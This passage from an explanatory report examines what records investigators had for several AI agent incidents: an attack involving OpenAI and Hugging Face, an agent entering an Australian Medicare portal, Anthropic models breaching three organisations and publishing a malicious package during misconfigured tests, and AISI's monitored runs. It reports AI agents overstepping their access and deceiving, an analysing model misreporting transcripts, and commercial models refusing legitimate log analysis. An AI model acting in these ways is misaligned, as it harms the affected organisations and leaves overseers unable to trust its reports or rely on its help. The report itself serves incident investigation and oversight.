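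Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol overlooked a large amount of data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described one agent's deception too charitably. The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

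Hugging Face also needed a model to analyse its logs. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

The three accounts are not fully independent. Hugging Face's timeline relies on OpenAI for the first stage of the attack, Wijk and colleagues rely on both companies for some technical details, and OpenAI drew on the work of Wijk and colleagues. Where all three agree, they may be repeating the same source.

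### Medicare, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

There is much less public evidence about three other cases. In one, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

Between 44 and 74 days passed before the discovery, depending on the day in August. A harness that deleted its logs after a day, or a model provider that deleted prompts after a month, would have destroyed its evidence before anyone looked for it. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been long enough, if it applied. To establish what the agent knew, whose authority it had and which rules bound it, an investigator would need the agent's transcript and its operator's records as well as the portal's log.

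On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests were misconfigured and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. At least three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. A developer that keeps records of its tests should easily identify its own model once it notices a breach, so a delay like this is more likely to come from the time taken to notice the breach or to decide to disclose it.

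The finding that the tests were misconfigured shows that the limits in force were not the ones Anthropic had intended, which partly answers the question about constraints. It does not show what any of the models had been told about those limits. Anthropic also reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. A transcript could show that the model published the package, but the number of systems that ran it would have to come from another source, such as download records or messages the package sent back.

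The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has reported on 122 monitored runs. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI described an incident involving AISI as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Because AISI is not the models' developer, its records give investigators a second source of evidence. With a fixed number of runs, investigators can also calculate how often a behaviour occurred. Even if it appeared in none of 122 independent runs, though, its true rate could be as high as about 2.4%, at the 95% confidence level. The number of runs alone does not show what any particular agent knew, what it was authorised to do or what constraints it was under.

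### How incidents become public

Four cases are too few to show how often agents' logs are good enough for an investigation. They are also a biased sample, because an incident that left no usable record would probably never be traced to an agent. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' work.

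For now, the organisations involved mostly decide what to publish and when, and they can revise their accounts later. Dubach describes how Hugging Face replaced a strong claim about answer keys with a more cautious one about apparent connections, and how OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections are a strength because readers can see what each company knew at the time.

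In the best-documented case, investigators had more evidence than is typical because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and kept their full reasoning. A business whose refund agent runs on a hosted model would usually have much less.
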